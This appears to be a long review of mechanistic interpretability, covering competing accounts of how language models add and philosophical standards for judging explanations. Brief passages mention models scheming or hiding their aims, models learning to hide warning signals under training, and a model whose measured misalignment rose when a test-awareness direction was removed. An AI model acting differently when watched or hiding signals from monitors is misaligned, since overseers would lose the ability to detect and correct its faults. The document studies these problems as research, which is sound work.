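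Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of this on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should be completed with "Denmark". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this. If the features interact this way in the original model, the cross-layer graph gives the right answer by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues did not establish that they do, and the separate transcoders are also only approximations. The cross-layer graph is simpler and easier to read. On a prompt of this type, cross-layer paths from the input to the answer averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the separate transcoders.

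More systematic tests gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same changes inside both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew much larger over subsequent layers. Larger dictionaries reproduced the original model's outputs better but were slightly less faithful on this test, so matching outputs more closely does not guarantee a more accurate mechanism.

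### Heuristics, helices and a calculator

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and others, 2024) studied addition in models whose weights are public. It argued that language models do arithmetic through many neurons that each apply a simple rule and together favour the right answer, rather than through a single procedure. One neuron, for example, is associated with results between 4 and 6 and promotes the number 5.

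Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more orderly account for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In these models, they found, a number a is represented approximately by nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value grows steadily while the others trace circles, so together they form a kind of helix. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted values into GPT-J in place of the real activations for one of the numbers. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of them that also used nine values. As a null baseline, they also fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, which had no such effect.

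Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer. Their main evidence is that a helix for a + b appears at the last token and strongly affects the answer. This shows that the model represents the sum in circular form, but it could have computed the sum in another way. The matrix account of the permutation networks had the same gap. They also used helices to model individual heads and neurons in GPT-J, which narrows the gap but doesn't rule out a different way of combining the two numbers.

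In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, which might suggest that it adds by moving round the circle in steps of a twelfth.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the addition as several small sums in parallel, one for each circle.

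| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These remainders fit 14, but also 4, 24 and 34, so the model needs larger circles or some other estimate of size to choose between them. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that fall into groups by period and carry out these sums for ordinary addition, months, weekdays and hours.

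Their best evidence comes from patching between tasks. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama usually answered "February". When they copied the result of a question about months into an addition problem, Llama never answered with a month, and it gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high. The patched results also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Adding on a 12-month circle would have erased that difference. Even on questions that Llama gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching revealed the right sum in 63 per cent of cases. On those questions, the error came in the conversion back to a month.

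The evidence that the circles drive the answer is weaker. Feucht and colleagues could steer Llama's answers by changing its position on the circles, but only after making the circles ten times their natural size. They take this as a sign that these features alone may not override the rest of the computation, and Goodfire calls its explanation "compelling, but incomplete". *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a personal research page, reports reproducing the probes that find the circles, using separate code. That supports the claim that the circles exist, but a probe can't show how the model uses them.

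### Which accounts of addition conflict

| Account | Model | Parts it describes | How the model finds the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | Several language models | Neurons | Many simple rules vote |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, mainly | Directions in activations | Rotation on a helix |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features | A size estimate combined with a table for last digits |
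| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons and directions | A small sum on each of several circles |

Simple rules and circles conflict partly because they describe the same thing in different terms. A neuron that is active for sums such as 4, 14 and 24 follows a simple rule, and it also marks a position on the circle of period 10. The 28 neurons in Llama fit both descriptions. Similarly, Haiku's last-digit path has the same function as the period-10 circle, and its size path has the same function as the larger circles and the straight line. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the helix method.

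Some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95, a pattern that a few circles cannot easily describe. Ameisen and colleagues take this as a sign that the helix leaves something out. They also admit that some of their less important features may be side effects of how the transcoder divides up a circular representation.

Explanations conflict over how the two numbers are combined. An addition table has separate entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, so removing one entry should harm only the sums that use it. A rotation handles all pairs in the same way, so it has no separate entry to remove. In Haiku, the interventions and the transcoder's weights support the table. That result may not hold for Llama, because the argument that a table is necessary assumes units that only add up their inputs, whereas Llama's neurons multiply two totals. Such a neuron could multiply a gate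 that opens when the sum is above 4.5 by a second total that is positive when the sum is below 5.5. Its output would then be positive only for a sum of 5, without a table.

Studies also disagree about which components perform which parts of addition. Zhou and others, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), found that feed-forward blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly work out properties such as whether it is odd or even. In GPT-J and Llama, however, feed-forward blocks seem to do both. Zhou and others mainly studied a version of GPT-2 with extra training on addition, so both findings may be correct for the models studied.

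Evidence from several models and methods therefore supports the division between size and last digits, but models may differ in how they combine the two numbers. No comparison here applies both methods to the same model. Researchers could train a transcoder on Llama 3.1 8B, make attribution graphs with Anthropic's open-source library, and check whether the graphs contain an addition table at layer 18. If they do, ablating the neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified would show whether Llama itself contains the table or only the transcoder does.

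## Proposed standards for believing, using or pursuing an explanation

Researchers disagree about what standard an explanation of a neural network must meet. Realists require it to describe a mechanism truly, while pragmatists require it to help with a stated task more than a simpler method would. Others treat it as a statistical estimate, which needs a margin of error and a comparison with rival explanations. Philosophers of science have also given reasons for working with explanations that may be false. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, the method for editing facts in a network works well, although the account of fact storage it is based on is doubtful.

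### True and false claims about mechanisms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the realist view. A network that succeeds on inputs it never saw in training must have picked up regularities in its training data, and they argue that it does so by forming internal structure. That structure is the reason for the network's answers, so an explanation can get it right or wrong. They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

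- It concerns the network itself, not the surrounding software, such as the program that picks a word from the network's probabilities.
- It refers to things that really exist inside the network.
- It traces a chain of causes step by step.
- It makes predictions that a test could contradict.

They also separate two kinds of faithfulness. Suppose a network quadruples a number by doubling it twice, and a researcher proposes that it triples the number and then adds the original. For an input of 5, both procedures end at 20, so the proposal is faithful to the network's behaviour. But after the first step the network holds 10, while the proposal predicts 15. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at every layer. The faithfulness scores for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit compared only outputs.

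A researcher applying this definition needs a rule for matching the steps of an explanation to activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted rule can match almost any algorithm to them. Realists can answer that this is a problem about evidence, not about truth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that its criticisms do not refute realism, but points out that a realist who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates.

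Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true division into parts. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in a mechanism, then explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real, and the question determines which one matters. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A realist can accept most of this, because descriptions at two levels can both be true. But the doubling and tripling procedures make conflicting claims about the same step, so they cannot both be true.

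The realist programme also depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. If the conjecture is false for some behaviour, that behaviour may have a true explanation that nobody can understand.

### Explanatory virtues

Realists need a reason to prefer one explanation when several fit the data. *Evaluating Explanations*, by the same two researchers, collects properties that philosophers regard as signs of truth and gives formulas for most of them.

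- Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data used to build it, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to later data.
- Co-explanation is how much better it predicts several results together than one at a time.
- Simplicity can mean few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation.
- An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves the balance between its accuracy and its complexity.
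- An explanation is lawful if it appeals to general principles about neural networks.

For co-explanation, the researcher compares the probability of all the results together with the product of their separate probabilities:

co-explanation = log₂ [P(all results) / (P(result 1) × P(result 2) × …)]

Suppose that, on one explanation, the same head copies names in both English and French text. Under that explanation, ablating the head has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the copying in each language, and the two ablations will succeed or fail together. If both succeed, the joint probability was 0.5, compared with 0.25 under two unconnected explanations, which is an advantage of one bit.

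Hard-to-vary explanations are at a local maximum of this score:

score = log₂(accuracy) − complexity in bits

An explanation that takes 20 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ scores −30. Adding a 6-bit exception that raises the probability to 2⁻⁶ lowers the score to −32, so the exception is not worth adding. If it raised the probability to 2⁻², the score would be −28 and the researcher should adopt it. The score uses only data already gathered, although the paper also justifies it by success on new data.

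*Evaluating Explanations* rates circuit explanations well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on fruitfulness, co-explanation and lawfulness. Researchers usually study circuits one at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. The paper compares listing a model's features to naming beetle species without learning how they evolved. Sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary, because a researcher can always enlarge the dictionary or allow more active latents, and some latents affect the model's output so little that their values can change almost freely. One proposed remedy is to score a dictionary by the length of the message needed to describe the activations, so that adding a latent improves the score only if it shortens the message.

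The main difficulty is that the virtues can conflict, and interpretability has no agreed measure of simplicity. Training also doesn't have to produce a simple mechanism, and the account of induction heads became more complicated as it became more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* claims only that an explanation with more of the virtues is more likely to be true when everything else is equal. This doesn't help to choose between explanations that tie, such as the two equally simple one-node circuits in the OR network.

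### The ambitious programme

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should still aim to understand networks fully. He compares other approaches to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the running program, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. The comparison is most relevant when a model's behaviour can't settle the question, such as whether it is scheming, or hiding its aims. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

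Gao's criteria are strict. To test explanations of features, researchers would replace the model's activations with those the explanations predict, and check that the model performs as well as before. To test circuits, they would use causal scrubbing or something stronger. Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them as explanations improve. He admits that this creates poor incentives, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one.

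He cites his team's work on models with sparse connections as a sign of progress. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each, 1,664 in total, and doesn't explain the blocks of neurons. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The team also replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, whereas Wang and colleagues used averages over similar sentences, which preserve more information about the task. But the team trained these models from scratch to be easier to interpret, and neurons picked at random from them are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

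A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objects that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. Self-repair and negative heads make even weaker assurances hard to get. Another commenter replies that the alternatives are limited too. If developers train a model against a warning signal, the model may learn to hide the signal without correcting the fault, and deeper understanding may be harder to evade. On this view, a research programme is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work.

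Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but argues that the attempt is worthwhile because success would bring large benefits. This is a reason to pursue ambitious explanations, but not an extra reason to believe existing ones.

### Beating simpler methods

By contrast, Nanda (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned over the previous year from reverse-engineering networks to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours it now considered important, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and complex environments. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

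The pragmatic case starts from the observation that it is easy to do research that makes no real progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore asks researchers to choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe advanced AI, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it. The team's own comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes revealed a weakness that labels and reconstruction scores had not exposed, which shows how such a task can change a research plan.

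A proxy task can also mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the programme, objects that the programme gives researchers no way to notice when a task has stopped tracking its goal. The review acknowledges that the programme partly addresses this by mentioning Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it) and recommending red-teaming (deliberately looking for failures).

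According to the same review, subtracting a direction associated with awareness of being tested from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its measured rate of misalignment from 0 to 8 per cent. This result shows the appeal of the pragmatic approach, because an evaluator can use it without knowing the circuit behind the direction. But to interpret the rise, the evaluator also needs to know what happens after subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about usefulness tests in general, which can also produce false discoveries if they lack a null baseline.

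Another objection is that nobody can foresee which explanations will be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the effects of their theories before inventing them. The programme is easier to defend as advice about the next project than as a rule for the whole field, and Nanda limits his recommendation to researchers who share the team's goals.

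Interpretability has a mixed record of practical success. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits the discovery of induction heads with helping researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers, even though the three-step account of those heads was incomplete. But he could not point to a clear success in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and instructions. As far as the public knew, circuit analysis played no part. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

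### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would have researchers treat an explanation as they treat an average from a survey. They should be able to state which questions it must answer, how much weight each question has, which kinds of explanation they are willing to consider, and how they measure error. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest risk:

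risk(e) = weighted average, over all questions q, of the error in e's answer to q

Suppose the questions about the OR network cover only its normal outputs and the effects of setting A or B to 1. The circuit {A} then gives one wrong answer, when an experimenter sets B to 1 while the input is 0. If that question has a tenth of the total weight and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1, the circuit's risk is 0.1. If the researcher leaves the question out, the risk is zero, and {A} ties with the circuit that includes both nodes. Under the proposal, the researcher may include the question or leave it out, but must report the choice so that readers can see which questions the score covers.

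The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail.

| Failure | Meaning | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the random start, the prompts or the settings | Repeat the analysis and report the spread |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Report the remaining error, or allow other kinds |
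| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Report all of them, ask more questions, or restrict the permitted kinds |
| Mismatch | The measurement concerns something other than the claim | Test the claim itself, and compare with a null baseline |

As a null baseline, researchers can use a network with random weights, give new random weights to a single block, shuffle the labels, or use a snapshot from early in training. Randomly rotating the activations tests whether a finding depends on the particular neurons. Several of these checks take no more computation than one run of the model, and 20 random versions are enough for a simple significance test. If the real network scores higher than all 20, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

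*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many past improvements, such as random baselines and limits on the capacity of probes, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is its answer to anyone who says that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. Choosing the questions is a harder problem. When a network has redundant paths that work only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. That exemption is reasonable only if researchers say which of their results are exploratory.

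### Disclosed assumptions and public audits

A precise estimate can still answer the wrong question. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that "validation is not identification". Validation shows what changed after an intervention, while identification requires assumptions under which that change supports one particular mechanism. A large patching effect, for example, supports a proposed pathway only if the patch did not wake a dormant one, which was the central issue in the dispute over editing facts. Economists face a similar problem when they estimate causes from observational data. They still argue about their assumptions, but they expect one another to state them. Lin and Liu propose that an interpretability paper should:

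- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
- list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, show how the result would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
- discuss how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant path, that patching activates no parallel path, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

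Lin and Liu searched ten papers for such disclosures. Six discussed some assumptions, but none had a dedicated section on them. Lin and Liu also report no dedicated sections in a further audit of 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point, although one person did the coding and the papers were not a random sample.

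Researchers who see their work as engineering may consider these standards unnecessary. Lin and Liu reply that such researchers can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. A more serious worry is that authors will paste in standard paragraphs to satisfy it. The proposed safeguard is for reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

Lan and colleagues propose that researchers keep checking explanations after publication. They want a shared platform for replications, negative results and partial results, because much useful criticism appears in chat servers, forum posts and private messages, where newcomers can't easily find it. They expect guidelines to develop from the practices that hold up on the platform. Comparable standards already exist for reporting gene-activity experiments in biology and for grading evidence in medicine.

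The platform would also record which claims depend on which assumptions. If a claim needs three independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all three hold is about 0.73. If a new experiment lowers one of those probabilities to 0.1, the chance falls to about 0.08, and the platform would warn everyone who relies on the claim. Such warnings would have been useful when later studies undermined the assumption that sparse autoencoders find a model's own units. However, researchers rarely know such probabilities, and the assumptions may not be independent, so Lan and colleagues want people to verify any automatic score.

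They also answer pragmatists who think practical success is enough. Someone has to define success, and a benchmark for steering a model may leave out cases that matter in use. They respond to the worry that standards would stifle new ideas by saying that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. The platform has no active community yet, so its benefits remain a prediction.

### Inferring mechanisms, and a warning from a microprocessor

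Hu and colleagues propose principles for deciding which claim a result supports, since researchers can't determine this from disclosure alone. Several of the earlier cases depended on the questions these principles raise.

| Principle | Question | Case in which the answer mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | Would another measurement give another result? | The indirect-object circuit's score depended on the ablation |
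| 1. Object | Are these the right units? | Retrained autoencoders produced different latents |
| 2. Use | Does the network use the information it represents? | Llama represents months on a circle but adds them as ordinary numbers |
| 3. Role | What does the part do? | A head that lowers the right name's logit suppresses copying in general |
| 4. Organisation | How do the parts depend on one another? | Two accounts of permutation networks described single neurons correctly but missed how they combine |
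| 5. Invariance | What stays the same elsewhere? | Different modular addition networks use waves but combine them differently |

The first two numbered questions after measurement have clear precedents in neuroscience. Experimenters could still decode the details of a task from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons individually selective for them, so the information was not confined to those neurons. In human vision, many areas carry information about the category of object a person sees, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify it.

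Hu and colleagues expect answers to one question to reopen others. They apply the same caution to models trained on scientific data, treating a mechanism inside such a model as a hypothesis about the world that needs independent evidence from outside the model. But the principles set no threshold for belief, so two researchers can follow them and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.

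*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) shows what can happen when researchers skip some of these questions. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a chip from early home computers. They treated running three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. When they disabled its transistors one at a time, nearly half made no difference and a similar number stopped every game, but some stopped only one.

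These transistors carry out general operations, such as parts of addition, and a game fails if it needs the damaged one, so it would be wrong to call one a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The ablations correctly identified which transistors mattered but gave a misleading picture of what they did. Other analyses found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen, which also revealed little about how the chip works. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor exactly, so better recordings would not have solved the problem.

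Engineers understand the 6502 well, so the study doesn't show that such systems are impossible to understand. Engineers describe the chip in terms of larger parts, such as adders and registers, which the experiments didn't recover. Jonas and Kording also didn't use the patching and scrubbing methods that interpretability researchers have since developed. They recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are already known, but this is only a partial solution for neural networks. A network built to follow a known algorithm may be unlike networks trained in the ordinary way, whose algorithms researchers may not know.

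### Acceptance without belief

Researchers have to make choices before such doubts are settled. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. A physicist can use a theory of electrons to design experiments and explain their results without deciding whether electrons exist.

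This is still a demanding standard, because the theory has to be right about all observable events, including those nobody has checked. The three-step algorithm for the indirect-object task does not meet it, since the model usually succeeds on sentences where the algorithm gives no answer.

Van Fraassen distinguished observable from unobservable things by whether people can perceive them without instruments, a test that does not apply neatly to neural networks. Researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, but they have to posit features to make sense of those numbers, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles. Someone could therefore accept a dictionary of latents as a reliable way to predict what the model will do without believing that the model itself is divided into those latents.

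Realists reply that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Van Fraassen answered that scientists discard unsuccessful theories, so we should expect the surviving ones to be successful whether or not they are true. Fact editing gives some support to his caution, since edits succeeded even in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

### Pursuing an explanation that may be false

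In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan separated the question of which research tradition to accept from which to pursue. He argued that people should accept the tradition that has solved the most important problems, after allowing for its failures and internal difficulties, but can rationally pursue one that is solving problems faster, even if its total is still small. Suppose one approach has solved 50 problems, only one of them this year, and another has solved five, four of them this year. Laudan would advise accepting the first and working on the second. He thought this distinction explained why scientists took up Galileo's physics before it could match the achievements of Aristotle's.

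The rate of progress can mislead, because a new approach may start with the easiest problems or with lenient tests. Sparse autoencoders produced striking results in 2023 and 2024, before researchers compared them with random networks and strong probes. A follower of Laudan could reply that pursuing them was still reasonable, because it led to those comparisons. Pursuing an approach risks time and money, but a researcher can stop without having believed anything false.

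In "False Models as Means to Truer Theories" (1987), William Wimsatt explained how false models can help, using gene mapping as one example. Suppose genes A, B and C lie in that order on a chromosome. Breaks in the chromosome separate A from B in 10 per cent of offspring, and B from C in 20 per cent. If two breaks never happen together, A and C should be separated in 30 per cent. If breaks happen independently, a second break sometimes reunites A and C, and the figure should be 26 per cent. If the observed figure is 28 per cent, both assumptions are false, but the geneticist can compare it with the two predictions and learn that one break makes another nearby less likely.

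A false model is useful in this way only if researchers can trace its errors to particular assumptions. They could do this for induction heads because they scrubbed each claim separately, which showed that the claim about queries was the weakest. A single faithfulness score for the whole account would have shown that something was wrong, but not where.

### Repairs and evasions

Almost any explanation can survive a bad result if its defenders add another assumption. In "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970), Imre Lakatos asked when this is legitimate. He described a research programme as a core of claims its followers protect, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to change. A change is progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions succeed. A programme degenerates when its changes only accommodate results already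 known.

When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed another planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to its calculated position. Astronomers later proposed a planet to explain Mercury's orbit too, but nobody found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained the orbit.

Researchers could explain away almost any failed ablation by claiming that other components compensate for the damage. For GPT-2, McDougall and colleagues supported this claim by identifying how two of the compensating heads work and measuring their share of the compensation. A broader label for the cat-and-car neuron would need a similar test, on images chosen after the researcher fixes the label.

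Lakatos set no limit on how long researchers could stay with a degenerating programme. It may recover, and he thought staying was reasonable as long as they admitted its poor record. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit the standard never requires anyone to stop. Lakatos replied that journals and funders could still use it to justify refusing support. That helps institutions more than it helps a researcher deciding whether to try one more repair.

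### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

The distinctions in Carl Craver's "When Mechanistic Models Explain" (2006) help researchers judge how far an explanation has progressed. A how-possibly explanation describes parts that could produce the behaviour if they existed and worked together as proposed. A how-plausibly explanation also fits what researchers already know about the parts. A how-actually explanation describes the parts that do produce the behaviour.

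Craver's main example is the model of nerve impulses that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Their equations predicted the shape of the impulse very well and could be read as describing particles that move to open and close gates in the cell membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that a good fit was not evidence for this mechanism. Later research on ion channels established how the membrane works. The claim that language models add by rotating a helix is at a similar stage, because the helix fits well but how the model combines the two numbers remains uncertain.

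Craver treats completeness as separate from accuracy, so an incomplete explanation can be right about every part it includes. A mechanism sketch has gaps, which writers often hide behind filler words such as "encode" or "process". An attribution graph with error nodes is a sketch whose gaps are visible. Filling those gaps would make it more complete, but the result could still be a how-possibly explanation if the replacement model works differently from the original model.

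There is no rule for how much evidence is needed to call a plausible mechanism an actual one. The labels are most useful for choosing the next experiment, because an explanation with a gap needs a search for the missing parts, while a how-possibly explanation needs a test against a rival.

### Where the standards disagree

| Explanation | As a claim about the mechanism | As a tool | As a statistical estimate | As something to pursue |
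|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step account of induction heads | Incomplete | Helped in designing other models | Low score on a strict test of one model | Worth pursuing, since the test located the weakest step |
| Storage of facts in middle layers | Partly supported | A poor guide to which layer to edit | Successful edits do not identify the storage site | Worth testing against dormant pathways |
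| Sparse autoencoder latents as a model's units | Unsupported for the whole dictionary | Helpful for exploring, weaker than probes for known concepts | Needs retraining and random baselines | Depends on whether new designs solve the known faults |
| ρ-set account of permutation networks | Close to the truth for about half of the networks | No practical task so far | Guarantees for some networks, none for many others | Worth extending to the remaining networks |
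| Planning the word "rabbit" | Good evidence for one couplet | No comparison with a simpler method | Frequency of planning unknown | Worth testing on more poems |

Pragmatists and realists disagree most about the ρ-set account. Realists would count it among the best explanations in the field, because Wu and colleagues derived guarantees from it. A pragmatist could agree and still give the work a low priority, since few people need a network that combines permutations. An ambitious researcher would reply that methods have to work on such networks before anyone can trust them on larger ones.

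The realist is harder to satisfy about where a model stores facts. A developer who only wants to change an answer can choose which layer to edit by trial and error and ignore where the fact was stored. Lin and Liu would not object if the developer reported only that the edit worked, but they would ask for assumptions and tests if the developer claimed to have changed the place where the model stores the fact.

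The views also differ on what to do when explanations are tied. If {A} and {B} have passed the same tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* requires the researcher to report both. A pragmatist may use either, provided both have the same implications for the planned use. A realist will want an experiment that distinguishes between them, and Laudan would let two research groups each pursue one.
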